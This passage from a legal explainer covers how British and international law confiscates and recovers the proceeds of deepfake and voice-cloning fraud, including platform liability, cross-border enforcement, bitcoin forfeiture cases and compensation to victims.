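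Money laundering is a more likely charge, because suspicion is enough. Section 329 of the 2002 Act makes it an offence to acquire, use or possess criminal property. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the Court of Appeal said that suspicion means thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that the relevant facts exist, and that a vague feeling of unease is not enough. The company had no reason to suspect this customer before the bank's warning, but afterwards anyone who had listened to the recordings would probably suspect that the subscription money came from fraud.

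Section 329 has an exception for people who gave adequate consideration, meaning a fair price or something of similar value in return. In *Hogan v DPP* (2007), the High Court held that once the defendant raises the point, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the consideration was inadequate. A subscription sold at the usual price would easily qualify. But the Act does not treat goods or services as consideration if the provider knows or suspects that they may help someone commit a crime. The exception would therefore not cover the £400 the company received after the warning.

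The exception does help with the first £320, which the company received innocently before the warning but might still have in its account when it begins to suspect. The law firm Willkie gives a similar example, in which a company buys another business and only later suspects that some of that business's contracts involved corruption. The exception would probably still protect the buyer.

The protection is limited. In *R (World Uyghur Congress) v National Crime Agency* (2024), a case about goods allegedly made with forced labour in China, the Court of Appeal held that paying adequate consideration does not stop property from being criminal property, according to i-law's headnote. A buyer can therefore be exempt under section 329 and still commit a separate offence under section 327 by transferring the property while knowing or suspecting its origin, as the law firm Fiona Bruce explains in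 its summary of the case. A voice company that discovers that an old payment came from fraud should report it to the National Crime Agency and get consent before moving the money, even to refund it.

Civil recovery is more generous because it has a good-faith exception, so the company could keep and spend the £320. The company could hardly argue that it received the £400 without notice, but that sum is far below the £10,000 minimum for a claim.

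A confiscation order after a conviction would be equally small. The case would be worth bringing only if the company had ignored many warnings. If 5,000 customers had each paid £400 after the company knew enough to suspect them, its benefit could reach £2 million. But each payment would have to come from crime, and a scammer who has not yet found a victim may be paying with lawful money.

### Platforms that carry scam advertisements

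Advertising platforms may earn far more from fraud than any software seller. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. According to another document, it earned about $7 billion a year from advertisements with clear signs of fraud.

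Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. The estimates also do not separate deepfakes from other scams, or fraud from illegal gambling and banned medicines.

According to the documents, Meta banned suspected advertisers only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Below that threshold, it charged likely scammers more to win its advertising auctions. Stone said the aim was to make them less competitive, and that tests showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue.

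Even so, a British court could not make a confiscation order for any of this income without first convicting the company of an offence. Carrying an advertisement that turns out to be fraudulent is not automatically a crime, because the scammer makes the false representation and the platform may not know that it is false.

Money laundering is again the most plausible charge, but the prosecution would need to show that someone whose knowledge the law attributes to the company actually suspected that a payment came from crime. The 95% threshold does not prove this, because even though an advertiser with an 80% score is clearly more than a fanciful risk, a score in a database does not establish what any person suspected. The extra amount charged to suspected advertisers is better evidence, since people at the company chose to charge it. However, it applies to a group of advertisers, some of whom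 will have been honest, and does not show that anyone suspected a particular payment.

Courts can already make scammers themselves repay money they took with the help of advertisements. Daniel Pugh used Facebook advertisements to attract investors to a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The FCA (2026), Britain's financial regulator, says investors lost £1.3 million. The court ordered Pugh to pay £452,286.80, the value of his available assets (FCA, 2026), but Facebook kept its income from the advertisements.

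Regulators can fine platforms without a criminal conviction, but a fine need not match what the platform gained. In one document, Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. In another, it estimated that advertisements with higher legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. If Meta's estimates were right, paying the fine would be cheaper than giving up the income. A confiscation order would remove that advantage, because the court bases it on what the company received.

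### When the company itself is guilty

For a long time it was hard to convict a large company of fraud or laundering in Britain, because the prosecution generally had to prove the offence against someone who represented the company's "directing mind and will", in practice often a director. This favoured large companies, where people below that level usually make the decisions about suspicious customers.

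Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has provided a broader test since 29 June 2026. According to the legal publisher Chambers (2026), an organisation commits an offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the organisation, whatever their job title. Having good procedures is not a defence for the organisation.

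The 2026 Act extends the senior manager test to every offence. This has a limited effect on scam income, because the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 had already introduced the test for economic crimes, including fraud and money laundering. The test could now also cover a company whose senior manager illegally obtains people's personal data to train voice clones, and a court could then confiscate any income the company obtained through the offence.

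If the head of advertising at a platform knew that certain accounts were paying with victims' money and told staff to keep taking it, both the manager and the platform could be guilty of laundering. The platform's benefit would be those payments. Unlike Fletcher, a large platform would have enough assets to pay the full benefit, so the confiscation order would probably be for the full amount. The main obstacle may be that, according to Chambers, section 250 does not make an organisation liable for conduct entirely outside the United Kingdom unless the organisation would have committed the offence by doing the same thing itself.

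Failure to prevent fraud, an offence in force since September 2025, does not require a guilty senior manager. A large organisation commits it if an employee, agent or other associated person commits a fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. An organisation is large if it meets two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. It has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

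A scammer who buys advertisements is not an associated person, because the scammer is a customer and performs no services for the platform. The offence therefore does not make platforms responsible for their advertisers' frauds. It would be more likely to apply if a salesperson at a large voice-cloning company helped a gang prepare its scam calls in order to win the subscription. An advertising agency that sold space on a platform's behalf could also count as associated, if the agency took part in the fraud to bring in business. Many voice-cloning start-ups will be too small for the offence to cover.

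A conviction for failing to prevent a crime can lead to confiscation. In 2016 the construction consultancy Sweett Group was convicted of failing to prevent bribery, and the court ordered the confiscation of about £851,000 on top of a £1.4 million fine. No court appears to have made a comparable order for failing to prevent AI impersonation fraud yet.

### Huione and Xinbi

Operators of online marketplaces can be guilty of the crimes they make possible. The US Department of Justice's *“Incognito Market” Owner Sentenced To 30 Years* reports that Rui-Siang Lin ran a drug marketplace with sales of more than $105 million. His offences included drug and money laundering conspiracies. In 2015 an American court ordered Ross Ulbricht, who ran the drug marketplace Silk Road, to forfeit about $184 million, the total value of its sales and not just his commission. Since *Honeycutt*, decided two years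 later, a court might be more reluctant to order an operator to forfeit more than he personally obtained. Ulbricht received a presidential pardon in 2025.

An English court would have to consider how the marketplace handles payments. Suppose a scammer buys a £1,000 face-swapping package, and the marketplace holds the money in escrow before passing £980 to the vendor. Under the old rules on accounts, the court could have treated the full £1,000 as the marketplace's benefit. It might now use the power introduced in June 2026 for money held temporarily to reduce that benefit to the £20 fee. But a judge may have less sympathy for a marketplace built for criminals than for a naive money mule.

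In the United States, the main measures in 2026 against Huione and Xinbi, the marketplaces that served Southeast Asian scam centres, did not depend on convictions. In June the Department of Justice announced that it had seized a cloud computing account used by Huione subsidiaries. *Justice Department Seizes Backend Infrastructure Used by the Huione Group* does not report any seizure of money. On the same day, the Treasury proposed adding a related company, H-Pay Service, to the rule that cuts Huione off from the American financial system.

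The United Kingdom imposed sanctions on Xinbi in March 2026, and the United States followed on 9 September. The US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026) reports that the authorities seized some of Xinbi's infrastructure and restrained about $52 million in cryptoassets on the same day. That brought the total restrained by the department's Scam Center Strike Force to about $938 million.

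The US Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* (2026) says Xinbi has processed $24 billion since around 2022, and the $52 million is about 0.2% of that. TRM Labs' *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026) puts the total at more than $36 billion. Both totals measure payments through the marketplace, and much of that money belonged to its customers, so they are a poor guide to how much Xinbi earned or still had.

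Restraint and sanctions do not transfer ownership, so the government has to obtain a forfeiture judgment to keep the $52 million. Sanctions block property in the United States or under the control of Americans, and can apply to suppliers whom no court has convicted. The Treasury also sanctioned SafeW Technology, a Singapore company whose messaging app Xinbi's users had adopted, and Anwen Technology, the Cambodian developer of its payment app. Sanctions are quick and broad, but they give a company that did not know who its customers were less protection than a trial would. A sanctioned company can petition the Treasury to remove it from the list.

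Infosecurity Magazine reported that Xinbi appeared to be offline afterwards and that Telegram had deleted its main channels. Its vendors may move again, as Huione's did.

### Domains and servers

Object-based confiscation also reaches instrumentalities, the property someone uses to commit a crime, so a scammer can lose a domain name bought with wages.

Domains ending in ".com" are relatively easy for American authorities to take because Verisign, a company in Virginia, manages all of them. In an affidavit published by the US Department of Justice, an FBI agent asked for a warrant to take a scam website's address through Verisign, without needing to find the site's owner. A laundering allegation also helps prosecutors in such cases, because the forfeiture rule for laundering extends to any property involved in the offence, whereas the general rule for wire fraud covers proceeds.

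The authorities have used this approach widely. The US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* announced the seizure of 503 scam websites and a Telegram channel, alongside a separate restraint of $700 million in cryptoassets. In November 2026 the FBI also seized the infrastructure behind FaceStealer, as Matthews (2026) reported in *The 6 stages of FaceStealer*. British courts can now order the suspension of domain names and internet addresses connected with serious crime, including some overseas. Suspension takes them out of use but does not transfer them to the state.

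Seizing servers and web addresses brings in no money. Scammers usually rent their servers, so the hardware belongs to a hosting company that may be innocent, and a fake bank's web address has no lawful buyer. Dutch police seized the entire infrastructure of VerifTools, a marketplace for false identity documents that had earned an estimated $6.4 million, according to SecurityWeek. The seizure recovered none of those earnings, which the authorities would have to find separately.

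But any customer accounts, payments and messages on a server may lead investigators to people who do have money. Police largely dismantled iSpoof in 2022 but kept looking for its British users. One was Olasukanmi Owoeye, who ran a team of callers from a flat in Kent. ROCU, the network of regional organised crime units, reports that victims contacted through his iSpoof account lost up to £277,000. In July 2026 a judge jailed him for three years and nine months, and he now faces proceedings under the 2002 Act. Unlike Fletcher's, his benefit will depend on how much of the victims' money he obtained.

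## Enforcing an order when people and assets are in other countries

A fraudster can live in one country, defraud people in another and keep the money in a third. English law determines whether an English court can try the offence and whether its confiscation order can count assets abroad, but whether anyone collects those assets depends mainly on the country where they are.

Offender B, who ran the voice-cloning ring with A, has so far stayed abroad. Suppose police arrest B at Heathrow Airport and an English court convicts B of conspiracy to defraud. B obtained £2,000,000 jointly with A, but the judge accepts that B has spent everything except an apartment in Spain worth £300,000, so the confiscation order is for £300,000.

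### Whether the court can try the offence

Under the Criminal Justice Act 1993, an English court can try a fraud if an essential part of it took place in England and Wales, or if the resulting gain or loss occurred there. A caller in Manila who tricks a father in Leeds out of £10,000 can therefore face trial in England without ever having been there.

The courts have taken a similar approach to money laundering. In *R v Rogers* (2014), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a man who lived in Spain and let fraudsters use Spanish accounts to receive money from victims in Britain. He had handled the money entirely abroad, but the harm in England was a sufficient link for him to be tried there. A money mule in another country who knowingly receives British victims' money could face the same charge.

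American courts apply the wire fraud statute to foreigners if the fraud made enough use of communications in the United States. In *Bascuñán v. Elsaca* (2019), the federal appeals court that covers New York required those communications to be a core component of the fraud. One email that happened to pass through an American server would probably not be enough.

A court can have jurisdiction over people it cannot bring to trial. If a caller stays in Manila and the Philippines does not extradite them, English prosecutors can try to use the rules on absconders or bring a civil claim against any property they find.

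### Whether the order can count assets abroad

Under the 2002 Act, a defendant's property counts wherever it is, so B's apartment is part of the available amount even though no English official can enter it. The judge does not need Spain's permission to make the order, because it requires B to pay a sum and does not transfer the apartment to the state.

The easiest way to collect is to make B sell the apartment and bring the money to England, which a compliance order can require. B faces a default sentence of up to five years for not paying. This pressure works because B is in an English prison, but it would have little effect on a defendant who absconded and plans never to return.

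Civil recovery is different because the order takes particular property. After an Israeli court convicted the businessman Israel Perry of a large pension fraud, the Serious Organised Crime Agency (SOCA), a forerunner of the National Crime Agency, found money in London belonging to him and his family. SOCA obtained an order freezing their property worldwide. In *Perry v Serious Organised Crime Agency* (2012), the Supreme Court held by a majority that Part 5 of the Act did not let the High Court make a recovery order over property outside the United Kingdom. The majority thought Parliament would have needed clearer words to give the court power over property that another state controls.

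Since the Crime and Courts Act 2013, the High Court can make a recovery order over property anywhere if the case has, or has had, a connection with the United Kingdom. It is enough, for example, that part of the fraud took place there. The change also applied to earlier cases. But the Act cannot oblige Spain to hand over an apartment there, so the UK enforcement authority still has to ask for Spain's help.

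### Sending an English order to Spain

Suppose B refuses to sell. The British authorities then need mutual legal assistance, which is formal help between states, and the work proceeds roughly as follows:

1. **Request.** The prosecutor finds the apartment in the Spanish land register and prepares a request under section 74 of the 2002 Act. It contains the confiscation order, the facts of the fraud, the amount still unpaid and a translation. The request goes through the central authorities that the two countries have appointed for this purpose.
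2. **Recognition or a fresh case.** A Spanish court can recognise the English order and enforce it, or Spanish prosecutors can apply for an order of their own. Recognition is usually quicker, because the Spanish court checks that the order meets certain conditions and does not decide again how much B gained. In a fresh case, the prosecutors have to satisfy Spanish law from the beginning, and B can dispute the evidence.
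3. **Realisation.** The Spanish authorities sell the apartment. Spanish law decides what a mortgage lender, a tenant or a spouse with a half share can claim from the price.
4. **Sharing.** The money is initially in Spain's hands. A treaty or an agreement for the particular case settles how much Spain keeps and how much goes to Britain, including for victims.

Section 74 reduces B's debt by whatever the sale brings in, even if the foreign state keeps the money. If the apartment sells for £280,000 after costs and Spain sends half of that to Britain, B then owes £20,000, even though Britain has received only £140,000. The rule is fair to B, who has lost the apartment either way.

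Recognition is quick partly because the enforcing court does not retry the case. In *Saccoccia v Austria* (2008), Austrian courts had enforced an American forfeiture order against a convicted launderer's assets in Vienna. He complained that he had not had a public hearing in Austria, but the European Court of Human Rights found no breach.

For cryptoassets, the prosecutor must first work out which country to ask for help. If an exchange holds the coins, the request normally goes to the country where the exchange operates. If the coins are in an unhosted wallet, the request is usually most useful in the country where somebody has the private key.

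### The treaties and laws behind a request

Britain can rely on several treaties in B's case. The table also includes the EU and American rules, which matter when other countries make or receive the request.

| Legal basis | Where it applies | What it offers for an order to pay a sum | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palermo Convention, Article 13 | Nearly every country | The requested state must enforce the foreign order or seek one of its own, including against property of corresponding value | The fraud must come within the convention, and the duty depends on what domestic law allows |
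| Warsaw Convention, Article 23 | Most European states, including the United Kingdom | If the debtor doesn't pay, the requested state collects from any property available | A long list of grounds for refusal |
| FATF Recommendation 38 | More than 200 jurisdictions committed to the FATF standards | Quick action on requests, including those for property of corresponding value | Not a treaty, so one state cannot rely on it in another's courts |
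| EU Regulation 2018/1805 | EU member states except Denmark and Ireland | Direct recognition between judicial authorities, using a standard certificate | Britain is outside it, and it does not cover purely civil proceedings |
| UK–EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement | The United Kingdom and EU member states | Enforcement of the order or an application for a local one, on a standard form | Requests go through central authorities, with more room to refuse than under the Regulation |
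| Title 28, section 2467 of the US Code | Countries that have a suitable treaty with the United States | A federal court can enforce a foreign order to pay the value of the proceeds | The Attorney General must approve the request |

The Warsaw Convention is especially useful to British prosecutors because it deals expressly with orders to pay a sum. The requested state is normally bound by the facts on which the requesting state's court based its decision, so a Spanish court could not reopen the question of whether B controlled the victims' money. The convention also lets Britain specify that Spain must not imprison B for failing to pay, so that B is not imprisoned in both countries for the same debt.

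EU states have a faster system among themselves. If a French court had convicted B, it could send a certificate directly to the Spanish authority, which would ordinarily have 45 days to decide whether to recognise the order. For 32 types of offence, including fraud and money laundering, the Spanish authority could not check whether the conduct was also a crime in Spain if the maximum sentence in France was at least three years. If the order brought in more than €10,000, the two states would normally share the money equally after dealing with victims' claims.

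If B's apartment were in Miami, Britain would need the US Attorney General to certify that enforcing the order was in the interest of justice. No court can review that decision. A federal court would then have to enforce the order unless it found a serious defect, such as a procedure incompatible with due process, a lack of jurisdiction, fraud in obtaining the judgment, or a failure to tell B about the proceedings in time for B to defend them. American prosecutors would not have to prove again that B gained the money.

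### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime could eventually fill some of the gaps between these arrangements. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and about 70 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. The United Kingdom and the European Union signed there, but the United States did not. The convention will enter into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification. As of early December 2026 it does not appear to be in force, so prosecutors cannot yet base requests on it. States can sign until 31 December 2026 and join by accession afterwards.

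Article 13 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime requires states to criminalise deception through a computer system that causes someone to do something they would not otherwise have done, when the offender has a fraudulent intent to gain money or property. A deepfake of a finance director on a video call fits this definition easily, and a cloned voice on an internet call should too. The convention's confiscation article repeats the Vienna Convention's wording on property of corresponding value. Unlike the Palermo Convention, it requires neither an organised group nor a cross-border offence, so it could also cover fraudsters who act alone.

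States that join the treaty will also have to let their authorities enforce each other's confiscation orders, with exceptions. They need only consider allowing confiscation without a conviction when the offender has died or fled.

Human rights organisations object mainly to other parts of the treaty. Its rules on sharing electronic evidence cover any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and some governments punish criticism that severely. A state can refuse a request if it believes the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, but each government decides whether to do so. The convention's value against fraud will depend on whether countries that host scam centres join it and answer requests.

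### Where requests for a sum of money fail

If B bought the apartment with wages, and it is in a country that confiscates only traced property, the court there probably won't confiscate it, because no part of it came from the fraud. British prosecutors cannot simply sue B there for a debt of £300,000 either, because courts in common-law countries traditionally refuse to enforce another state's penal judgments. If some stolen money did go into the apartment, the prosecutors can send the tracing evidence and ask for that part. They may recover it, but they lose much of the benefit of a value-based order.

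Dual criminality, the requirement that the conduct be a crime in both countries, is rarely a problem for the fraud itself, since lying to get money is an offence almost everywhere. It matters more for people and companies less directly involved. British courts can convict a launderer who only suspected that the money was criminal, or a large company that failed to prevent a fraud. Many countries require the launderer to have known, and have no offence of failing to prevent fraud.

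A foreign court may also object to how the English judge reached the total. B's order is simple because it covers one apartment that B owns. If it had included a house that B gave to a brother, a court in the country where the house is might see no reason to take it from the brother, especially if B had paid for it honestly. Amounts that depend on the criminal lifestyle presumptions could cause similar problems in countries that do not let courts presume that assets came from crime.

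Orders without a conviction are harder to enforce abroad. A state may classify a British recovery order as neither a criminal sentence nor an ordinary civil judgment, and have no procedure for it. Under the revised Recommendation 38, countries should help with such orders unless this would conflict with fundamental principles of their law, but a state without a procedure would still have to create one. Orders against absconders are made in the defendant's absence, and the Warsaw Convention lets states refuse to enforce such orders if the defendant did not have the minimum rights of defence.

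Even a successful request can take so long that interest pushes the debt above the asset's value. Interest of 8% on £300,000 is £24,000 a year. If Spain takes two years after the payment deadline to sell B's apartment for £300,000, B will still owe £48,000 and have no known property left to pay it. Meanwhile, the apartment may lose value or B may borrow against it. The authorities can ask Spain to freeze the apartment early, but this requires a separate request.

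Some governments have little interest in helping because they protect the fraudsters or profit from the fraud. North Korea joined the Palermo Convention in 2016, but nobody expects it to return money that its hackers stole. The state seeking to enforce an order must then find assets outside the uncooperative country. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that American prosecutors went to court on 23 November 2026 to forfeit more than $1.1 billion of the cryptoassets taken from Binance. A civil case against the assets can proceed without a defendant in the United States or help from North Korea. The Binance theft was a hack rather than a fraud, but the method would be the same for the proceeds of a deepfake scam.

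### Seng Hok Ling, Zhimin Qian and the keys in Britain

Between 2014 and 2017 the Chinese company Lantian Gerui collected the equivalent of about £4.6 billion from more than 128,000 investors. According to the judge's sentencing remarks in Southwark Crown Court's *Rex v Zhimin Qian and Seng Ling* (2025), much of the money went back to investors, but Zhimin Qian, one of the founders, and others took a large amount for themselves. Qian used some of it to buy bitcoin. The fraud did not involve deepfakes, but as with a scam centre abroad, the victims were in one country and the offender and the money were in another.

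Qian left China in July 2017 with a laptop holding a wallet of more than 70,000 bitcoin. She arrived in Britain that September under a false name, and an assistant, Jian Wen, later collected the laptop from Thailand. The two women travelled widely but avoided countries that had an extradition treaty with China.

British police seized the laptop from a safe deposit box on 1 November 2018. By then Qian had moved most of the coins to other wallets, and only 4,741 bitcoin, worth about £25 million, were still on the laptop. The police also seized other wallets, but they could not always access the coins. They recovered the cryptoassets between June 2021 and September 2025. The holdings were worth about £384 million when the police seized the devices and more than £1.5 billion by the time they recovered the coins.

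Qian disappeared, and one of her wallets went unused for five years. In February 2024, 8.2 bitcoin moved from it to an exchange account in the name of Seng Hok Ling, a Malaysian living in England who had arranged her housing and staff. The police, who were still watching the wallet, arrested both of them on the same day in April 2024, Qian in York and Ling in Leeds.

Ling received 67.7 bitcoin from Qian, worth about £2.8 million at the time, and converted it within days into other cryptoassets and several currencies. Some of it went to bank accounts in the United Arab Emirates, partly to pay for property in Dubai. He admitted entering into a money laundering arrangement, on the basis that he suspected but did not know that the coins came from crime. The judge jailed him for four years and 11 months.

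The Crown Prosecution Service's *Professional money launderer is ordered to payback over £5 million* (2026) reports the confiscation order that followed on 22 January 2026. The judge put both Ling's benefit and his available amount at £5,603,305.81, about twice the value of the bitcoin when he received it. The difference may reflect a higher bitcoin price or the criminal lifestyle presumptions.

Most of the order was easy to collect:

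| Part of the order | Amount | Share | Time to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money already in police hands, mainly from seized cryptoassets | £5,417,995.24 | 96.7% | The same day |
| Accounts in the United Arab Emirates | £185,310.57 | 3.3% | Three months |

Ling had given the police the PIN to his phone, which contained the seed words for one of Qian's wallets. Anyone who has this list of words can recreate the wallet's private key, so the police could move the coins themselves. Ling also gave up any claim to the property, and the judge who sentenced him expected an agreed order.

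Only the accounts in the Emirates required co-operation from Ling or a foreign court. He faced a default sentence of eight years for the whole order. Once the authorities had taken the money they already held, the rule on part payment would reduce this to about 98 days for the unpaid 3.3%, and he would normally serve half of that. A long default sentence therefore puts little pressure on a defendant when the money abroad is only a small part of the debt.

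In January 2025, the court had also ordered Wen to pay £3,126,572. She had bought two properties in Dubai, which were sold within a year. Because the order was for a sum of money, prosecutors did not need to trace the proceeds of the sales before the court could count her gain.

There is no confiscation order against Qian because, according to the Crown Prosecution Service, a civil recovery case had frozen her assets and she had none available to pay one. Prosecutors instead sued for the bitcoin in the High Court, which made sense because Britain already controlled the coins and could link them to the Chinese fraud.

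Britain needed China's help to prove where the money came from. A commentary published by Caixin Global (2025) describes the co-operation between the two countries' police as unprecedented and says both sides considered it crucial to Qian's guilty plea. Britain could collect the bitcoin without China's help because Qian had brought the keys with her. If she had left them with an associate in a third country, the British courts could have convicted her and still been unable to move the bitcoin.

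Britain and China may now have competing claims to the bitcoin. By the time of the High Court's March order in *Director of Public Prosecutions -v- Ms Zhimin Qian and another* (2026), more than 2,500 applicants had joined the claim against Qian and Wen. On 12 October the court ruled that Chinese law governs the investors' claims to own the bitcoin. The ruling covers about 16,000 claimants, who may receive only their original investment and interest, according to Caixin's *独家｜英高院裁定钱志敏案比特币追索适用中国法 受害者或与巨额增值无缘* (2026). The decision improves Britain's chances of keeping the coins, according to Law360's *Chinese Law To Govern Fraud Victims' £5B Bitcoin Claim*.

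China is pursuing the bitcoin through its own courts as well as relying on the investors. EconoTimes' *Tianjin Court Accepts Petition Seeking Confiscation of 61,896 Bitcoin (BTC) in Britain* (2026) reports that on 28 September a Tianjin court accepted a petition from Chinese prosecutors to confiscate it. A notice dated 13 October gave other claimants six months to apply. Even if the prosecutors win, the Tianjin court cannot move coins that the British authorities control, so China would have to ask Britain to recognise the order or agree to a division.

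British judges can do little to bring about an agreement to share recovered assets with another country. The High Court case *Director of Public Prosecutions v Joseph James O'Connor & Ors* (2025) concerned a British man whom an American court had convicted over the 2020 takeover of celebrities' Twitter accounts. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the High Court could make a recovery order but could not order Britain to share the assets with another state. It left sharing to negotiation between governments.

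### Chen Zhi and the Prince Group's bitcoin

The United States controlled Chen Zhi's bitcoin but had never had him in custody, whereas the British authorities arrested Ling and then used his phone to reach a wallet. In the US Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint in Rem*, the government lays claim to about 127,271 bitcoin and anything traceable to them. Chen denies the separate criminal charges against him.

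Cambodia, where the Prince Group had its headquarters, detained Chen and sent him to his native China in January 2026, after the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on the group. The United States and China have no extradition treaty, so an American trial looks unlikely. Without a conviction, prosecutors cannot obtain a money judgment against him, and they have to prove that these particular coins came from crime or were involved in it. According to a note on the legal site Mondaq, sending Chen to China does not stop the civil case.

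Bloomberg Government's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026) reports that Chen's lawyers asked the judge on 10 March to dismiss the claim and make the government explain how it obtained the bitcoin. American prosecutors say Chen kept the keys to the original wallets himself and laundered criminal money through LuBian, a bitcoin mining business with operations in China and Iran. Somebody took the coins from LuBian in December 2020, and they did not move again until June 2024. The United States announced in October 2025 that it held them.

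The government has not said how it got the keys. A Chinese state cybersecurity agency has accused the United States of being behind the 2020 theft. There are also innocent explanations, such as a hacker handing over the coins. James McGovern, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg that it makes sense for the government to keep its methods secret because disclosing them could damage later investigations.

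Chen also has a tracing argument based on the gap in the coins' history. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports that some of the most specific frauds in the complaint date from 2021 and 2022. Chen's lawyers argue that money from those frauds cannot have been mixed with coins that had been untouched since 2020. Prosecutors therefore need evidence of earlier crimes. The tracing argument would matter much less in a value-based case.

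ICIJ also found that a photograph prosecutors included in the criminal indictment as evidence of the group's violence had appeared in an unrelated story on a Mongolian-language website. This does not disprove the fraud allegations, but it shows how easily mistakes can occur when the alleged crimes and most of the witnesses are abroad.

Chen's detention could even help him be heard, because the rule against claimants who are avoiding an American prosecution does not apply to someone held in another country for crimes committed there. Prosecutors also argue that he lacks standing, meaning a sufficient legal interest in the bitcoin to contest the case. On 26 June 2026, MLex's *US asks judge to order Prince Group, founder to respond* (2026) reported that the government had asked the judge to make Chen and the company answer its interrogatories. These are written questions the government can use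 in a forfeiture case to test whether a claimant has a real connection with the property.

Dozens of others claim the coins, including people with American judgments against Iran over terrorist attacks, who say miners there produced the bitcoin with the regime's support. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public ruling on Chen's motion or on who will receive the bitcoin. If the judge decides that the government has not linked the coins to fraud, the government will not be able to keep them just because it controls the keys.

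## Returning money to victims and measuring what was recovered

A confiscation order creates a debt to the state. If the authorities collect £240,000 from organiser A, the father who was tricked by a cloned voice into paying has no automatic claim to any of it. He gets a share only if the court also makes a compensation order in his favour, or if he can reclaim money that investigators have traced.

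The rest can pay for more work against crime. The Home Office's *Summary of latest statistics* (2026) reports that, in the year to March 2026, an incentive scheme distributed £129.6 million of recovered money to agencies that use the 2002 Act. Victims received £26.1 million from confiscation orders in the same year.

### How confiscated money reaches victims

A compensation order requires an offender to pay a victim for loss the offence caused. Courts generally make one only when the loss is easy to establish, and leave complicated disputes to the civil courts.

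Few fraudsters can pay both a compensation order and a confiscation order in full. Until June 2026, a judge could direct confiscated money to victims only after finding that the defendant could not pay both. Beynon explains that the judge must now make a priority payment direction whenever the same proceedings produce both orders. Money collected under the confiscation order then goes first to any unpaid compensation. It also reduces the confiscation debt, so the defendant does not pay twice.

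Surcharges, unlawful profit orders and reparation orders for slavery victims have the same priority. The court officer who receives the money pays them in the sequence the court made them. It is less clear how compensation orders rank when a judge makes dozens of them on one day, as could easily happen after a voice-cloning fraud.

Suppose the judge orders A to compensate every victim in proportion to their loss. The ring took £2,000,000 and the authorities collect £240,000, so each victim receives 12% of their loss and the father gets £1,200 of his £10,000. He gets this share without having to trace his own money, and most of it comes from A's flat.

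Victims may receive more if the offender's finances improve. Under section 22A of the 2002 Act, in force since 29 June 2026, a court that increases a confiscation order can direct the extra money to victims. The explanatory notes give an example, which Beynon summarises:

1. A fraudster takes £50,000 from one victim, and the court sets the benefit at £50,000.
2. The fraudster has only £10,000. The court orders payment of that sum as compensation and makes a nominal confiscation order.
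3. Investigators later find another £30,000. The court increases the confiscation order and directs the £30,000 to the victim.
4. The victim has now received £40,000, and the confiscation debt is nominal again.

The victim is still £10,000 short, and a later application could cover that too. The total cannot exceed the loss.

A compensation direction can also help a victim who never had a compensation order, but only if the loss was known when the court made the confiscation order. Someone who learns years later that a relative's voice was cloned would probably not qualify. This could exclude many people, since most of those police warned about iSpoof never reported a loss.

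Victims may also have to wait longer. If the court sentences the defendant before dealing with confiscation, it generally cannot order compensation until the confiscation proceedings end. The judge must set a timetable at the sentencing hearing but can revise it, and the old two-year limit no longer applies.

The Home Office's *Proceeds of crime recovered* (2026) notes that courts cannot attach compensation orders to forfeiture or civil recovery orders, which the state can use without a conviction. A victim can instead ask the court to release traced property, but has to prove a right to it. If £3,000 of the father's money is still in the mule's account, he should ask for it before the magistrates forfeit the balance.

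This gap has grown with the use of account forfeiture. In the year to March 2026, forfeiture in fraud cases brought in £39.0 million, more than the £34.5 million from confiscation orders for fraud. Victims of fraud received £16.6 million, all from the confiscation orders, which is 48% of the money from those orders but only 23% of the combined total. The statistics exclude money that courts released directly to victims, so the true share is somewhat higher.

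### Banks that have already refunded the victim

Some victims have most of their money back long before a confiscation hearing. Under rules that took effect on 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms must usually refund customers whom a fraudster has tricked into making a domestic bank transfer. The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and small charities, up to £85,000 per claim. The firm can deduct an excess of up to £100 or refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, but it can do neither if the customer's vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.

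The sending bank pays the customer and recovers half from the receiving bank, which held the mule's account. If the father's bank deducts £100, he receives £9,900 and each bank bears £4,950.

The rules do not cover transfers abroad, or cash and gold that a victim hands to a courier. They also exclude a transfer to the victim's own account at a cryptoasset exchange, even if the victim then sends the cryptoassets to a fraudster. A company the size of Arup would not be eligible for reimbursement.

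Neither the refund rules nor the 2002 Act gives a bank an automatic share of confiscated money. A bank can ask the prosecutor to seek a compensation order, on the ground that the refund is a loss resulting from the offence. Courts order fraudsters to compensate banks they deceived directly, for example by lying in a loan application. The argument is weaker when the fraudster deceived the customer and the bank paid because a regulator required it to. The bank could also sue the fraudster.

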